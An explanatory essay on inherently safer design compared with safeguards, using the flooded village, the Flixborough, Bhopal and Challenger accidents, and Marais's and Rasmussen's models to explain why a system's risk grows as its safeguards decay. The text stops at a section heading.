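# Inherently Safe Design Versus Mitigation: When a System's Growth in Risk Can Be Removed at the Outset

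## What is the difference between removing a hazard and controlling it?

Inherently safer design is an approach to engineering in which designers remove or reduce a source of danger instead of adding protection around it. Chemical engineers named the approach in the late 1970s, and standards for weapons and machinery now rank the same idea first among safety measures. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces the practice back to prehistoric villages. People settling beside a river can reduce the danger of flooding by building on high ground, or they can build on the flat land next to the water and raise a dike.

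A village on high ground and a village on low ground behind a dike might both stay dry for a century, but only the second depends on someone maintaining the dike. Advocates of removing hazards argue more broadly that safeguards weaken over a system's life, so the risk they control gradually rises, while a hazard removed at the start stays gone unless someone reintroduces it.

A *hazard* is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm. In the low village, the hazard is that people live where the river can reach them. *Risk* covers how likely the hazard is, how likely it is to end in an accident, and how bad that accident would be. A *safeguard* is a particular protective measure, such as the dike or a watchman with a bell. Both are forms of *mitigation* because they leave the hazard in place and make an accident less likely or less harmful. Building on the hill is *elimination* because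 it removes the named hazard.

The word "named" matters because the river will keep flooding whatever the villagers do. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, points out that a hazard exists only relative to a system, and that analysts should draw the system's boundary around what its developers can control. She sees no point in including the climate, for example. By the same reasoning, villagers should record the hazard as "our homes stand below the flood line" rather than "the river floods", because they can control where they live.

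### The three parts of risk

Marais writes risk as a list of three items:

R = [ p(H), p(A given H), C ]

Here p(H) is the probability of the hazard, and p(A given H) is the probability of an accident once the hazard exists, which accounts for how long the hazard lasts. C is the consequences, which may be of several kinds at once, such as deaths, wrecked buildings and lost work.

In the low village, p(H) is 1 because the homes are always on the flood plain. Suppose the river overtops its banks once in twenty years and the dike fails in one flood out of ten. The yearly chance of an accident is then 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. A stronger dike lowers that chance. Boats and a warning bell don't change it, but they reduce C. Moving the homes uphill sets p(H) to zero, which makes the dike and the boats unnecessary.

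The sum is too simple. Marais warns that such probabilities are rarely independent of each other. A dike, for example, is more likely to fail in a great flood than in a small one. She also advises against collapsing the list into a single number, probability times consequence. She compares two lotteries with $10 tickets, one offering a 1 in 10 chance of $100 and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance of $100,000. Both have an expected value of $10, but few people would value them equally. Similarly, a plant with frequent small spills can have the same expected loss as a plant with one very rare catastrophe.

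Her worked case is a hypothetical office building whose designers worry about gas. They cannot control matches and electric sparks, so they take a gas leak in an office as the hazard and a fire as the accident. The six measures open to them act on different parts of the risk:

| Measure | Part of the risk it changes |
|---|---|
| Install no gas lines in the offices | p(H) becomes zero |
| Use leak-resistant tubing and joints | Lowers p(H) |
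| Inspect lines and joints periodically | Lowers p(H) |
| Sense leaks and shut off the gas | Lowers p(A given H), or the damage |
| Detect leaks and evacuate the building | Lowers C |
| Detect fire and start the sprinklers | Lowers C |

Only the first measure is elimination. The next two are harder to classify, because chemical engineers often define the hazard differently. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) defines a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that can cause harm and that nobody can remove without changing the material or the conditions of its use. On that definition, the hazard in the office is the flammable gas itself, which better tubing does not change, whereas on Marais's definition it is the leak, which better tubing makes rarer. Both definitions count removing the gas as elimination, but they differ on nearly every lesser measure, so a claim to have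 "reduced the hazard" means little until the speaker says which hazard.

### Flixborough and the lecture at Widnes

The modern form of the idea came out of a 1974 accident at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, where a cloud of vapour exploded. Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On* attributes the accident mainly to a badly engineered bypass in the pipework. It also lists changes that would have made the release much less severe, including a smaller stock of flammable liquid, a lower temperature, and a control room further from the plant. Each of these would have helped even with the bad bypass in place.

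Trevor Kletz, who worked on safety at the British chemical company ICI, focused on how much cyclohexane the plant held. The plant oxidised this flammable liquid under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so any leak would flash into vapour and spray. It held a great deal of the liquid because the reaction was inefficient. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that each pass converted only a little of the raw material, and the rest went round again and again, taking what he calls "free rides". Designers of the period did not usually choose such large quantities deliberately. In a passage reprinted in CEP (2012), the institute's magazine, Kletz admits that "we have given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory".

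Kletz's answer was the phrase "What you don't have, can't leak". Writers date it to 1977 or 1978 because he gave a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry at Widnes on 14 December 1977, and the journal *Chemistry & Industry* published the paper on 6 May 1978. He first called the approach "intrinsically safer". This later became "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain types of electrical equipment.

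Kletz asked designers of new plants to make a low inventory of dangerous material one of their aims, and thought that in many cases they would find they could achieve it. He did not want a ban on plants with large stocks, and he expected that alternatives would often prove impossible.

### Four strategies

Kletz's names for the methods of inherently safe design included "intensification" and "attenuation". The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, later settled on four plainer verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

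Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous thing. Hendershot describes a European company that used phosgene, a toxic gas, to make fine chemicals and stored many tons of it between one process and the next. The company developed a continuous process that made phosgene on demand and fed it directly into the process that used it, so none had to be stored.

Substitution means using something less dangerous. For many years manufacturers made acrylate esters by the Reppe process, which uses acetylene (reactive and flammable), carbon monoxide (toxic and flammable), nickel carbonyl (toxic and a suspected carcinogen) and hydrogen chloride (toxic and corrosive). Most production now starts from propylene, which is still flammable but removes the need for those four chemicals.

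Moderating means keeping the material but handling it in a milder form. In one of Hendershot's cases, a plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water. This reduced the distance a hazardous cloud would travel downwind after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the conditions of the leak.

Simplifying means removing complications that make mistakes more likely. AIChE reports that one plant found key relief valves installed backwards after maintenance. These valves let excess pressure escape. Their inlet and outlet flanges were identical, so the valves could be installed either way round. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only the correct way.

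These four affect risk differently. In the examples, the first three change the material, which mainly affects how bad the worst accident can be. The new flanges make an accident less likely, but the vessel behind the valve still holds the same pressure. Sandia National Laboratories (2012), a US government research centre, notes in its training slides that simplifying is not "first-order" inherent safety because the underlying hazard is still there.

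### Four categories of measure

A second classification covers every safety measure, including those that leave the hazard in place. Its categories are inherent, passive, active and procedural. Hendershot illustrates all four with a lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp blade spinning at high speed.

- An inherent measure gets rid of the blade, for example by cutting the grass with a string trimmer. (He also suggests sheep.)
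- A passive measure works simply by being there, with no sensor and no moving part. The mower's deck keeps hands and feet away from the blade.
- An active measure has to detect something and respond. A "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
- A procedural measure depends on what people do, such as wearing steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

Hendershot considers this the usual order of reliability, with exceptions, and expects a real system to need most or all of the four.

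People most easily confuse inherent safety with passive protection, because neither needs anyone to act at the moment of danger. Kletz illustrates the difference with fire insulation. Insulation doesn't need to be switched on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. Using a material that does not burn is inherently safer.

Some designs are hard to classify as inherent or passive. CEP discusses a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, and concludes that the label does not matter if the design is appropriate. That is reasonable for an engineer choosing a vessel, but the label matters when comparing removal with control, because the runaway can still happen and the vessel must be as strong on that day as when it was new. Hendershot's 2004 paper classifies such a vessel as passive, which seems right. AIChE uses a looser definition, and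 counts blast walls and earth banks as examples of moderating. When a plant is described as "inherently safer", it is therefore worth checking whether anything dangerous has actually been removed.

### The order of preference in two standards

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard by selecting a design or material that does without it.
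2. Alter the design to make an accident less severe or less probable.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as ones that interrupt the accident sequence.
4. Provide warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Designers move down the list when the higher steps are infeasible or insufficient. If an accident could be catastrophic or critical, the department tells them to avoid relying on the fifth step alone.

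The standard also formally separates removing a hazard from every other measure. It grades the probability of an accident from A, "frequent", to E, "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Level F, "eliminated", is for hazards that are no longer present, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard there. In the department's risk matrix, a catastrophic accident still counts as a medium risk even when it is improbable. The department's term "mitigation measure" includes elimination, but comparing the two requires the narrower sense, in which mitigation leaves the hazard in place.

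ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for machinery design, has a shorter list. SafetyCulture's *ISO 12100*, a summary from a software company, gives the order as inherently safe design, then safeguarding, then information for use. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, keeps all three. The 2003 edition ranks them this way because measures that belong to the machine itself are likely to stay effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and users may ignore instructions.

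The two standards differ in what their top step covers. ISO's includes both avoiding a hazard and reducing risk through the machine's own design features, while the Department of Defense treats these as its first and second steps. A designer who has reduced a hazard without removing it can therefore claim ISO's top step, but only the second step under the Department of Defense's standard.

### Why engineers say "safer" and not "safe"

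ISO uses the term "inherently safe design". Chemical engineers mostly prefer "safer", partly because no design removes every hazard. Leveson (2003) writes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that "nothing is absolutely safe". Hendershot calls the propylene route to acrylates inherently safer than the Reppe process, but not inherently safe, because propylene is flammable. Sandia National Laboratories defines a technology as inherently safer only in comparison with another technology, with respect to stated hazards, in a stated place and for a stated population.

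Calling a system "inherently safer" describes its hazards, not its overall risk. Sandia's slides compare crossing a country by land with flying on a commercial airline. The aircraft has many hazards that a car or train lacks, including an altitude of 10.3 kilometres and a speed of 970 kilometres an hour. Travel by land is inherently safer with respect to those hazards, but it does not necessarily kill fewer people per journey, and airlines have a much better safety record than driving. Extensive, well-maintained safeguards can keep the risk of a very hazardous system low, but only for as long as they stay extensive and well maintained.

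In the strict sense, then, an inherently safe design lacks a particular hazard, and whether a design qualifies depends on how that hazard is described. The village on the hill qualifies if the hazard is defined as "homes below the flood line". AIChE also describes a refinery that moved its control building and offices to a remote site, but concedes that the move separates people from the chemical hazard without removing it. People move away from the danger in both cases, but the refinery still has the chemicals it chose, whereas the villagers could do nothing about the river.

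Reducing a hazard leaves some of it in place. Murphy and Ackroyd make this point about moderating, which lessens the frequency or impact of an accident without removing the hazard. The company that makes phosgene on demand no longer keeps tons of it in a tank, which is a very large improvement, but the pipes still contain phosgene whenever the process runs. Kletz set the practical target at using so little that it hardly matters if it all leaks out. If a plant uses more than that, it needs safeguards, which people have to maintain for as long as the plant operates.

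## Why does a system's risk tend to rise after it goes into service?

A safeguard can stop working long before anyone needs it. A seized gas shut-off valve looks the same as a working one, so if the pipes don't leak for another year, nobody finds out until then. The other ways in which risk grows are just as hard to notice, because people can alter a plant, skip a check or build houses behind a dike without immediate harm.

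### Wear and late tests

Engineers rate a valve like this by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work at the moment someone needs it. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a technician tests the valve every T years and repairs any fault. Just after a test the probability is zero. After t years it has risen to 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when failures are rare. It climbs in almost a straight line from 0 to λT before the next test, so the average is half the peak:

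average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If a valve has a failure rate of λ = 0.02 a year and is tested every year, the average probability that it won't work when gas leaks is 0.01. If the test interval slips to four years, the probability rises to 0.04, even though the valve itself hasn't changed.

The building's manager would probably not notice the rise in risk. Suppose the gas leaks once in ten years. With yearly tests, a leak would coincide with a failed valve about once in 1,000 years, and with tests every four years, about once in 250. A manager who let the tests slip to every four years would save three quarters of the cost of testing and have a 96 per cent chance of seeing no such failure over the next ten years.

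The formula alone does not predict that risk will rise. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* lists the usual assumptions, including a constant failure rate and tests that return the equipment to "as good as new". If these hold and the tests happen on time, the average PFD stays constant. Risk rises when tests run late, when the valve ages and its failure rate, λ, increases, or when tests fail to detect a fault.

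The last of these is easy to overlook. Lundteigen (2007) points out that a functional test differs from a real emergency and never reveals some hidden faults. For example, a technician might close the valve on still gas, when a real leak would require it to close against full flow. If a tenth of the valve's failures were of this kind, they would build up at 0.002 a year with nothing to reset them. After twenty years they would have added about 0.04 to the probability of failure, which is as bad as the four-year schedule, even if nobody had ever missed a test.

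Procedures also decay. Hoff (2023), in *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects*, notes that they need routine training just as mechanical safeguards need maintenance.

### Changes that break the original assumptions

A safeguard in perfect condition can still stop protecting people if the system around it changes. Nancy Leveson argues in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, that accidents often result from safe designs that became unsafe. This happens when a change to the system or its surroundings invalidates an assumption behind the original hazard analysis.

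People often miss changes that violate a system's safety assumptions because they rarely know what those assumptions were. Leveson observes that engineering records tend to describe what the designers did in great detail but leave out why. Working out whether a change affects safety can then mean repeating the original analysis, which is enormously expensive. An engineer dealing with a broken pump is likely to skip that analysis and judge a change by whether it gets round the pump.

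That is roughly what happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. In December 1984, a storage tank released a cloud of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical that the plant made to produce pesticide. About 2,000 people died within a short period, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. Others have died of the effects since.

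Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace part of the danger to the pipes that carried vapour away from the tanks. Union Carbide, the American parent company, required stainless steel for all equipment handling methyl isocyanate (MIC), because rust turns MIC into a solid that clogs pipes and stops valves from sealing. Its Indian subsidiary built the vent pipes from cheaper carbon steel. The engineers justified this on the grounds that a constant flow of nitrogen kept out the moist air that would make the pipes rust.

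Soon after the plant opened, the staff stopped using the pumps that moved MIC to the pesticide unit, presumably because the pumps kept failing. They used nitrogen pressure to push the liquid out instead. To build up enough pressure they had to keep the vent valve shut except when filling the tank, and this interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipes. The pipes rusted and the solid started to clog them, so the staff began washing them out with water.

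MIC reacts violently with water. Before the change of pumping method, nobody had needed to bring water near it.

The engineers who chose carbon steel were relying on the nitrogen, which others later redirected to try to solve a pump problem. Bloch and Vaughen quote a 1985 report by Indian government scientists, who found that the plant's staff had come to accept both the clogging and the washing as routine. Someone with a written note that carbon steel was acceptable only while nitrogen flowed could have seen the chain of events at the time, though it is easier to see in hindsight.

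### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

Nobody at Bhopal set out to make the plant more dangerous. The industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen thought this was typical, and in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) he proposed a general model of how ordinary work moves an organisation towards an accident.

People doing a job always have some freedom in how they do it. Rasmussen pictures this freedom as a space with three edges. The company fails economically past one edge, the workload becomes unacceptable past another, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Managers push everyone away from economic failure, while workers look for ways to save effort. People also constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. The two pressures turn this random movement into a steady migration towards the edge of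 safe work.

Rasmussen explains why people don't notice as they get close to the limit of safe operation. I think this explanation is the most useful part of the paper for anyone who relies on safeguards.

A hazardous plant has several layers of defence, so when one person skips a layer, the others hold and there is no visible effect. How close that person comes to causing an accident depends on which layers people in other departments have skipped, and no one person can see all of this. Rasmussen therefore expects layered defences to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

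His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part of the business economically. He also cites court reports on Flixborough, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and concludes that none of these accidents happened because independent errors coincided by chance.

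This evidence was gathered by working backwards from accidents, so it can't show how many companies faced the same pressures and never drifted, or drifted and then recovered. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* gives the model some further support. It uses system dynamics, a method of simulating feedback loops, to reproduce the migration. This suggests that the account is coherent, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions can't establish how common drift is.

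### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related theory to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had expected no erosion of the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found one that had eroded by 0.053 inches but had still sealed its joint.

In Marais's summary of Vaughan's theory of the *normalisation of deviance*, a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge that the risk has gone up, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. After enough repetitions, the organisation tolerates a level of risk it would have refused at the start.

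Marais thinks this is wrong about Challenger. The risk had been there all along, and the erosion gave the engineers new evidence of it without making the rings any less likely to seal. After too little analysis, they concluded that the joint was performing within its limits. She puts more of the blame on faith in the back-up ring. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one with no dependable back-up, yet many engineers still believed that the second ring would hold if the first did not. That belief contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather.

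The two accounts are closer than Marais allows, since she also writes that NASA's limits of acceptable performance "were stretched and reinterpreted". But her objection still matters, because if the joint was dangerous from the first flight, Challenger is a poor example of a growing hazard and a better example of a weakening safeguard, NASA's own review process. Marais describes a culture that moved from "prove it's safe" to "prove it's unsafe", and on the eve of the launch the worried engineers could not prove that the rings would fail.

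### Performance shows now, safety shows later

According to Marais, capable people let their organisation's reviews weaken because they can see quickly whether output is up and costs are down, while the benefits of safety appear only over years, mostly as accidents that didn't happen. A manager who cancels a training course can point to the saving this quarter, but one who keeps it has no visible result to show.

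On this view, safety and performance conflict mainly in the short term, because a serious accident eventually does great harm to performance too. Marais adds that organisations are often unaware of trading one for the other. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a part of the International Space Station. The countdown emphasised the schedule, even though managers said that safety came first.

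Marais describes several patterns that follow from this, which she draws as feedback loops. One, "Eroding Safety Goals", begins with a gap between how safe an organisation wants to be and how safe it is. The organisation can close the gap by improving, which costs money and takes a long time to show results, or by lowering the goal, which works at once. For example, a plant that has fallen behind on its yearly valve tests can hire more technicians, or it can clear the backlog by declaring that tests are now due every two years. Managers then have less reason to improve because the gap is smaller, and having lowered the goal once, they find it easier to do so again.

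Marais counts repeatedly postponing a goal's deadline as a subtler form of changing the goal itself. She suggests tying the goal to an outside standard, so that people can see when someone tries to change it. Reorganisation is a less reliable remedy. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office and raised the safety function to the level of associate administrator, but the Columbia accident seventeen years later revealed many of the same weaknesses.

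Another of her patterns concerns the side effects of safety fixes. When a plant's equipment keeps breaking down, managers blame poor maintenance, write more detailed procedures and discipline workers who depart from them. This may reduce errors in a particular task for a while, but the workers take it as a sign of mistrust. Some of the skilled ones leave for more interesting jobs, and others follow the new procedures blindly, even where the procedures are wrong. People also hide problems because reporting them now invites punishment. The managers then know less about their plant than before, so they misdiagnose the next breakdown and respond with still more procedures.

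Marais cites research on American pilots that illustrates how the threat of prosecution can lead people to hide problems. When the Federal Aviation Administration protected pilots from prosecution if they reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When the agency withdrew the protection, reports fell to about a sixth. The actual number of near-collisions is unlikely to have risen and fallen that much, so the change was probably in how many of them pilots reported.

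### Building behind the dike

The danger can also grow when the protection hasn't weakened, because people move into the area it protects. This is known as the *levee effect*.

In the low village from the previous section, the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 200. If 100 homes stand behind the dike, the village loses an average of half a home a year. If several dry decades persuade people that the land is safe and the village grows to 400 homes, the average loss rises to two homes a year. Strengthening the dike so that it fails half as often would then reduce the average to one home a year, still twice the original loss.

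In terms of Marais's three-part list, the probabilities have stayed the same or improved, but the consequences have grown. An inspector who looks only at the dike will find nothing wrong. Each family decides separately to build a house there, seeing that the neighbours have stayed dry.

The dike cuts the chance of flooding by a factor of ten, so average losses return to their undefended level once the village has ten times as many homes as it would have had without the dike. A given valley may not grow that much, and some of the growth might have happened anyway. But long before that point, the village has exchanged frequent small floods for a rare and very large one, in which far more people would need boats to escape.

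Rasmussen noticed a similar adaptation in machines and workplaces. When engineers widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, people tend to use up the extra margin. His examples are radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. He also warns that a redesign can make a system less safe if the final loss of control becomes more abrupt.

### Bhopal in the second half of 1984

At Bhopal, several of these causes acted together. The following table gives the condition of the safeguards around the plant's MIC tanks on the night of the accident. Most of the table comes from Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarises Union Carbide's own investigation. The entry on the spare tank comes from an article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019).

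| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition on 2 December 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at around 0°C | Shut down since June; MIC at roughly 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction in the tank | Disconnected |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralise escaping vapour with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October, manual start only |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping vapour | Out of service for maintenance |
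| Spare tank | Hold MIC in an emergency | Not empty |

HSE says the flare had been out for about three months, while the 1985 article gives the starting date as unknown. But the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), which is independent of the company, also reports that the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare were all unavailable. Union Carbide's executives admitted in March 1985 that running without refrigeration violated company standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*.

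In late October the plant also sent a batch of MIC contaminated with chloroform to tank 610 instead of the tank for substandard product. Between 450 and 900 kilograms of water then got into tank 610, by a route that is still disputed. Union Carbide suggested that someone might have added the water through the nitrogen line, by accident or on purpose, or that it came from workers washing out nearby pipes without first fitting the plates that would have sealed them off.

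At 10.20 p.m. on 2 December the pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar. The shift changed at 10.45, and at 11 p.m. the new operator read 1.7 bar. Both figures were within the normal range, so the operator assumed nothing was wrong. Soon after midnight the pressure exceeded the gauge's range. A working temperature alarm could have warned the operator, and if the MIC had been kept cold, it would have reacted more slowly and left more time to respond.

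A single cause can disable all of a plant's safeguards, so the risk can be higher than its designers calculated. Designers often justify a stock of dangerous material by multiplying the failure probabilities of its safeguards, which assumes that they fail independently. If four safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands, this method predicts that all four will fail together once in a hundred million. The safeguards at Bhopal did not fail independently. The plant was losing money. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, making the pesticide there cost four times as much as in the United States, and the company had decided to close the plant and was on its last production run. A company about to close a plant has little reason to spend money on any of its safeguards.

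The end of production may also have made the plant look safer than it was. The plant had stopped making MIC in October, but tank 610 still held 41 tonnes of it. According to the 1985 article, people let the safeguards lapse without recognising that the hazard remained.

That article attributes the scale of the disaster to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". This claim deserves some suspicion because it rests on a report by the company responsible for the design. The 2019 article lists safeguards that would have been inadequate even in good working order. The scrubber could not have handled such a large flow of gas, and the water curtains reached only 10 metres, while the gas escaped from a stack 30 metres high. Some of the risk at Bhopal was therefore present when the plant opened, and the decline of 1984 added to it. The plant's design was not obviously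 unusual, since Ellis notes in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that similar facilities around the world had the same kind of tank and protective systems.

### When risk stays level or falls

Union Carbide also stored MIC at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. According to the 1985 article, that plant always kept its MIC at or below 5°C. The company maintained this safeguard at Institute but abandoned it at Bhopal, so the decline at Bhopal was not inevitable.

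By the λT/2 formula, a plant that goes back from four-yearly to yearly tests cuts its average probability of failure from 0.04 to 0.01. Records from offshore oil and gas platforms show how many failures testing can catch. Willis Towers Watson's *How to ensure critical element dependability* reports a British study of emergency shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed. About 180 of these valves failed in the seven years to March 2014. Tests revealed two thirds of the failures, about 120, so crews could remove a hidden risk by repairing the valves before an emergency. The figures can't show whether the valves became more reliable over the period, because operators reported few failures before mid-2009.

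Organisations also learn from accidents. After a launch-pad fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA set up one of the best system safety programmes of its time. Regulators can force improvements too, and Marais gives the example of nuclear power, where they impose minimum standards.

Safety improvements are hard to sustain. The 1986 inquiry into Challenger described NASA's "silent safety program", a decline Marais explains with a pattern she calls "Complacency". Close oversight brings the accident rate down, and once accidents are rare, the oversight looks like an unnecessary expense and managers cut it. Accidents do not return immediately, which seems to confirm that the cut was harmless. By the time they do return, few people connect them with a budget decision made years earlier. Rasmussen similarly thought that safety campaigns can keep an organisation back from the boundary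 of safe operation, but only for as long as someone sustains them.

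## Why should removing the hazard at the start stop that rise?

Late tests, rust and shrinking budgets make a plant more dangerous by weakening its safeguards. Building behind a dike puts more people in reach of the flood if the safeguard fails. Neither process has anything to work on if the hazard isn't there. Most people who favour removal have something like this in mind, but the full argument takes more steps:

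1. While a hazard is present, the chance that it leads to an accident depends on how well the safeguards around it work.
2. Safeguards become less effective over a system's life unless people keep working on them, and people often stop.
3. The risk from a guarded hazard therefore tends to rise.
4. An absent hazard cannot cause an accident, whatever condition the safeguards are in.
5. A hazard that designers have removed stays away unless a later change brings it back.
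6. Such changes are rare enough, or people notice them soon enough, that they add less risk than decaying safeguards would.

Conclusion: over the system's life, removing the hazard leaves less risk from that hazard than guarding it does.

People do bring hazards back, so the argument depends on how often they do so and how long it takes anyone to notice. Advocates tend to stop short of this, at the fifth statement, as if "it stays away unless someone brings it back" were enough. The conclusion also covers only the named hazard, not any new hazard in whatever the designers install instead.

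### The reason in ISO 12100

ISO 12100's reason for ranking inherently safe design first is a short version of this argument, and it has hardly changed in over twenty years. The main difference is that safeguards which might "fail or be violated" in the 2003 edition can "fail or be defeated" in the 2025 draft revision from ISO. (The revision is still unfinished. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, a vote went against that draft, and a third one came out for comment in August 2026.)

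"Defeated" covers deliberate bypassing, as when an operator ties back a safety gate to get the job done faster. According to the draft, people are more likely to bypass a protective measure that is unreliable or hard to maintain. Deterioration can therefore lead to further loss of protection, as when a worn sensor stops the machine for no reason several times a shift and someone eventually disconnects it.

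ISO claims only that inherent measures are "likely" to last, and it appeals to experience without citing data. The claim also covers every inherent measure, including those that only reduce a risk. To tell whether removing a hazard should be treated differently from reducing a risk, we need a way to compare individual measures.

### Five attributes of a safety measure

Marais offers one in her thesis. She describes each design option by five attributes:

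- *Scope* is what the option acts on. It can address the hazard itself, an inadequate control action (such as a valve that stays open during a leak), or a control flaw, which is the reason the action was inadequate (such as interference on the valve's signal wire).
- *Type* is what the option does. In order of preference, it can eliminate its target, make it less probable, control the hazard once it occurs, or limit the damage.
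- *Effectiveness* is how well the option does this. For an option that lowers a probability, it is the size of the drop. For an evacuation plan, it is the expected reduction in injuries.
- *Stability* is how long the option stays effective without further attention. For a physical part, Marais uses the mean time to failure. For a procedure, she thinks nobody can usually predict when people will stop complying, and asks analysts at least to record that they may.
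- *Observability* is how easily people can tell whether the option is in place and working. Complicated procedures score badly because people can depart from them in more ways. So do procedures that need special skills, because a supervisor without those skills can't judge the work.

Most safety comparisons cover only scope, type and effectiveness, which describe how much safer a system is on the day it opens. Stability and observability describe what happens afterwards, and a measure can do well on one group and badly on the other.

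Marais's analysis of the space shuttle Columbia has an example. Engineers had assumed that a piece of foam could not damage the wing's leading edge, but during re-entry a hole in the wing let hot gas reach the structure inside. One remedy is to show employees a film of a test in which foam destroys the leading edge. Marais thinks this could be highly effective, since people who believe that foam is dangerous will look for damage. But people forget, so managers would have to repeat the training, and it is difficult to observe what someone believes. Rebuilding the inside of the wing to withstand the heat would last much longer, provided the material did not deteriorate, though such a wing might be too expensive or impossible to make.

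Stating the scope of an elimination also helps prevent exaggeration. An engineer who shields the valve's signal wire has eliminated one control flaw, and in Marais's scheme that improvement is as stable as any other elimination. But the gas is still in the building, and the valve can fail for other reasons.

### The office gas lines

Marais applies the attributes to the six measures for her hypothetical office building, where the hazard is a gas leak in an office. All six have the same scope, because they address the hazard directly, but they age very differently.

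| Measure | Type | What could weaken it | How easily people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep gas lines out of offices | Eliminate | Someone reroutes the lines, for example during refurbishment | Easily, by looking at where the lines run |
| Leak-resistant tubing and joints | Reduce probability | Maintenance crews fit cheaper replacements | Easily at first, but every replacement needs another check |
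| Periodic inspection of lines and joints | Reduce probability | Inspections become rarer or less thorough | With difficulty, because a poor inspection can look like a good one |
| Leak sensors and gas shut-off | Control the hazard | Sensors deteriorate | By testing, if the testers do their job |
| Leak detection and evacuation | Limit damage | Sensors deteriorate and people forget the drill | By testing the sensors and practising the evacuation |
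| Fire detection and sprinklers | Limit damage | Sensors and sprinklers deteriorate | By inspection, with the same doubt about the inspectors |

Marais does not consider the tubing nearly as stable as an absent pipe, even though it has no moving parts and needs nobody to operate it, because someone will eventually replace a joint and the new one may be worse. The tubing's effectiveness therefore depends on what the building's owners buy later.

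Inspection is one of the six measures in the table, but four of the others rely on it, because somebody has to notice the cheap joint, the dead leak sensor and the blocked sprinkler. It is also the measure that managers find hardest to check. Slack inspection weakens all five mitigations, so a building that uses them all has fewer than five separate defences. Marais advises against relying on inspection alone, and combines it with the other four.

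She considers elimination maximally stable because it needs no inspection or preventive maintenance to stay effective and does not physically wear out. For example, a pipe that isn't there cannot corrode. Gas lines also stay where builders put them until someone makes an effort to move them.

The best reason for treating elimination differently is that a removed hazard comes back only if people do something to bring it back. A safeguard such as a sensor can stop working without anyone deciding that it should, and the failure leaves no record. To get gas back into the offices, people would have to reroute a pipe, which takes drawings, builders and money. Each of these gives someone a chance to ask why the offices had no gas in the first place.

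Elimination can also fail before the building opens, if poor communication or careless work puts gas lines where the plans don't allow them. Marais lists four ways this could happen and twelve ways the leak sensors and shut-off valve could fail. The timing of these failures matters more than their number, because an inspection of the finished building can rule out a misplaced gas line, while a shut-off valve that passes its test today may seize within a year.

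After that walk, Marais says, the analysts need take no immediate further action on the hazard. She still asks that somebody monitor the system as it evolves, in case the hazard arises again, and that analysts update their work whenever anyone considers changing the system or its surroundings change. These requests are consistent with her claim that elimination needs no attention, because they apply only when something else changes. The owners of a building without gas have no regular check to make, whereas the owners of a shut-off valve have to check it on a schedule even if the building never changes.

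Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024) requires refineries and chemical plants in Contra Costa County, California, to look again for inherently safer options whenever they propose a major change that could reasonably cause a major accident. A major change includes any alteration to a process that introduces a new hazard or increases an existing one.

A rule triggered by a change works only if people recognise the change. Suppose a tenant in Marais's building brings in a portable heater with its own gas bottle. Gas can now leak in the office even though every pipe is where it should be, and an inspector who checks only the pipes will report that the hazard is still absent. The inspector has to look for gas in any form, because that is what the designers meant to keep out.

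### A model with invented numbers

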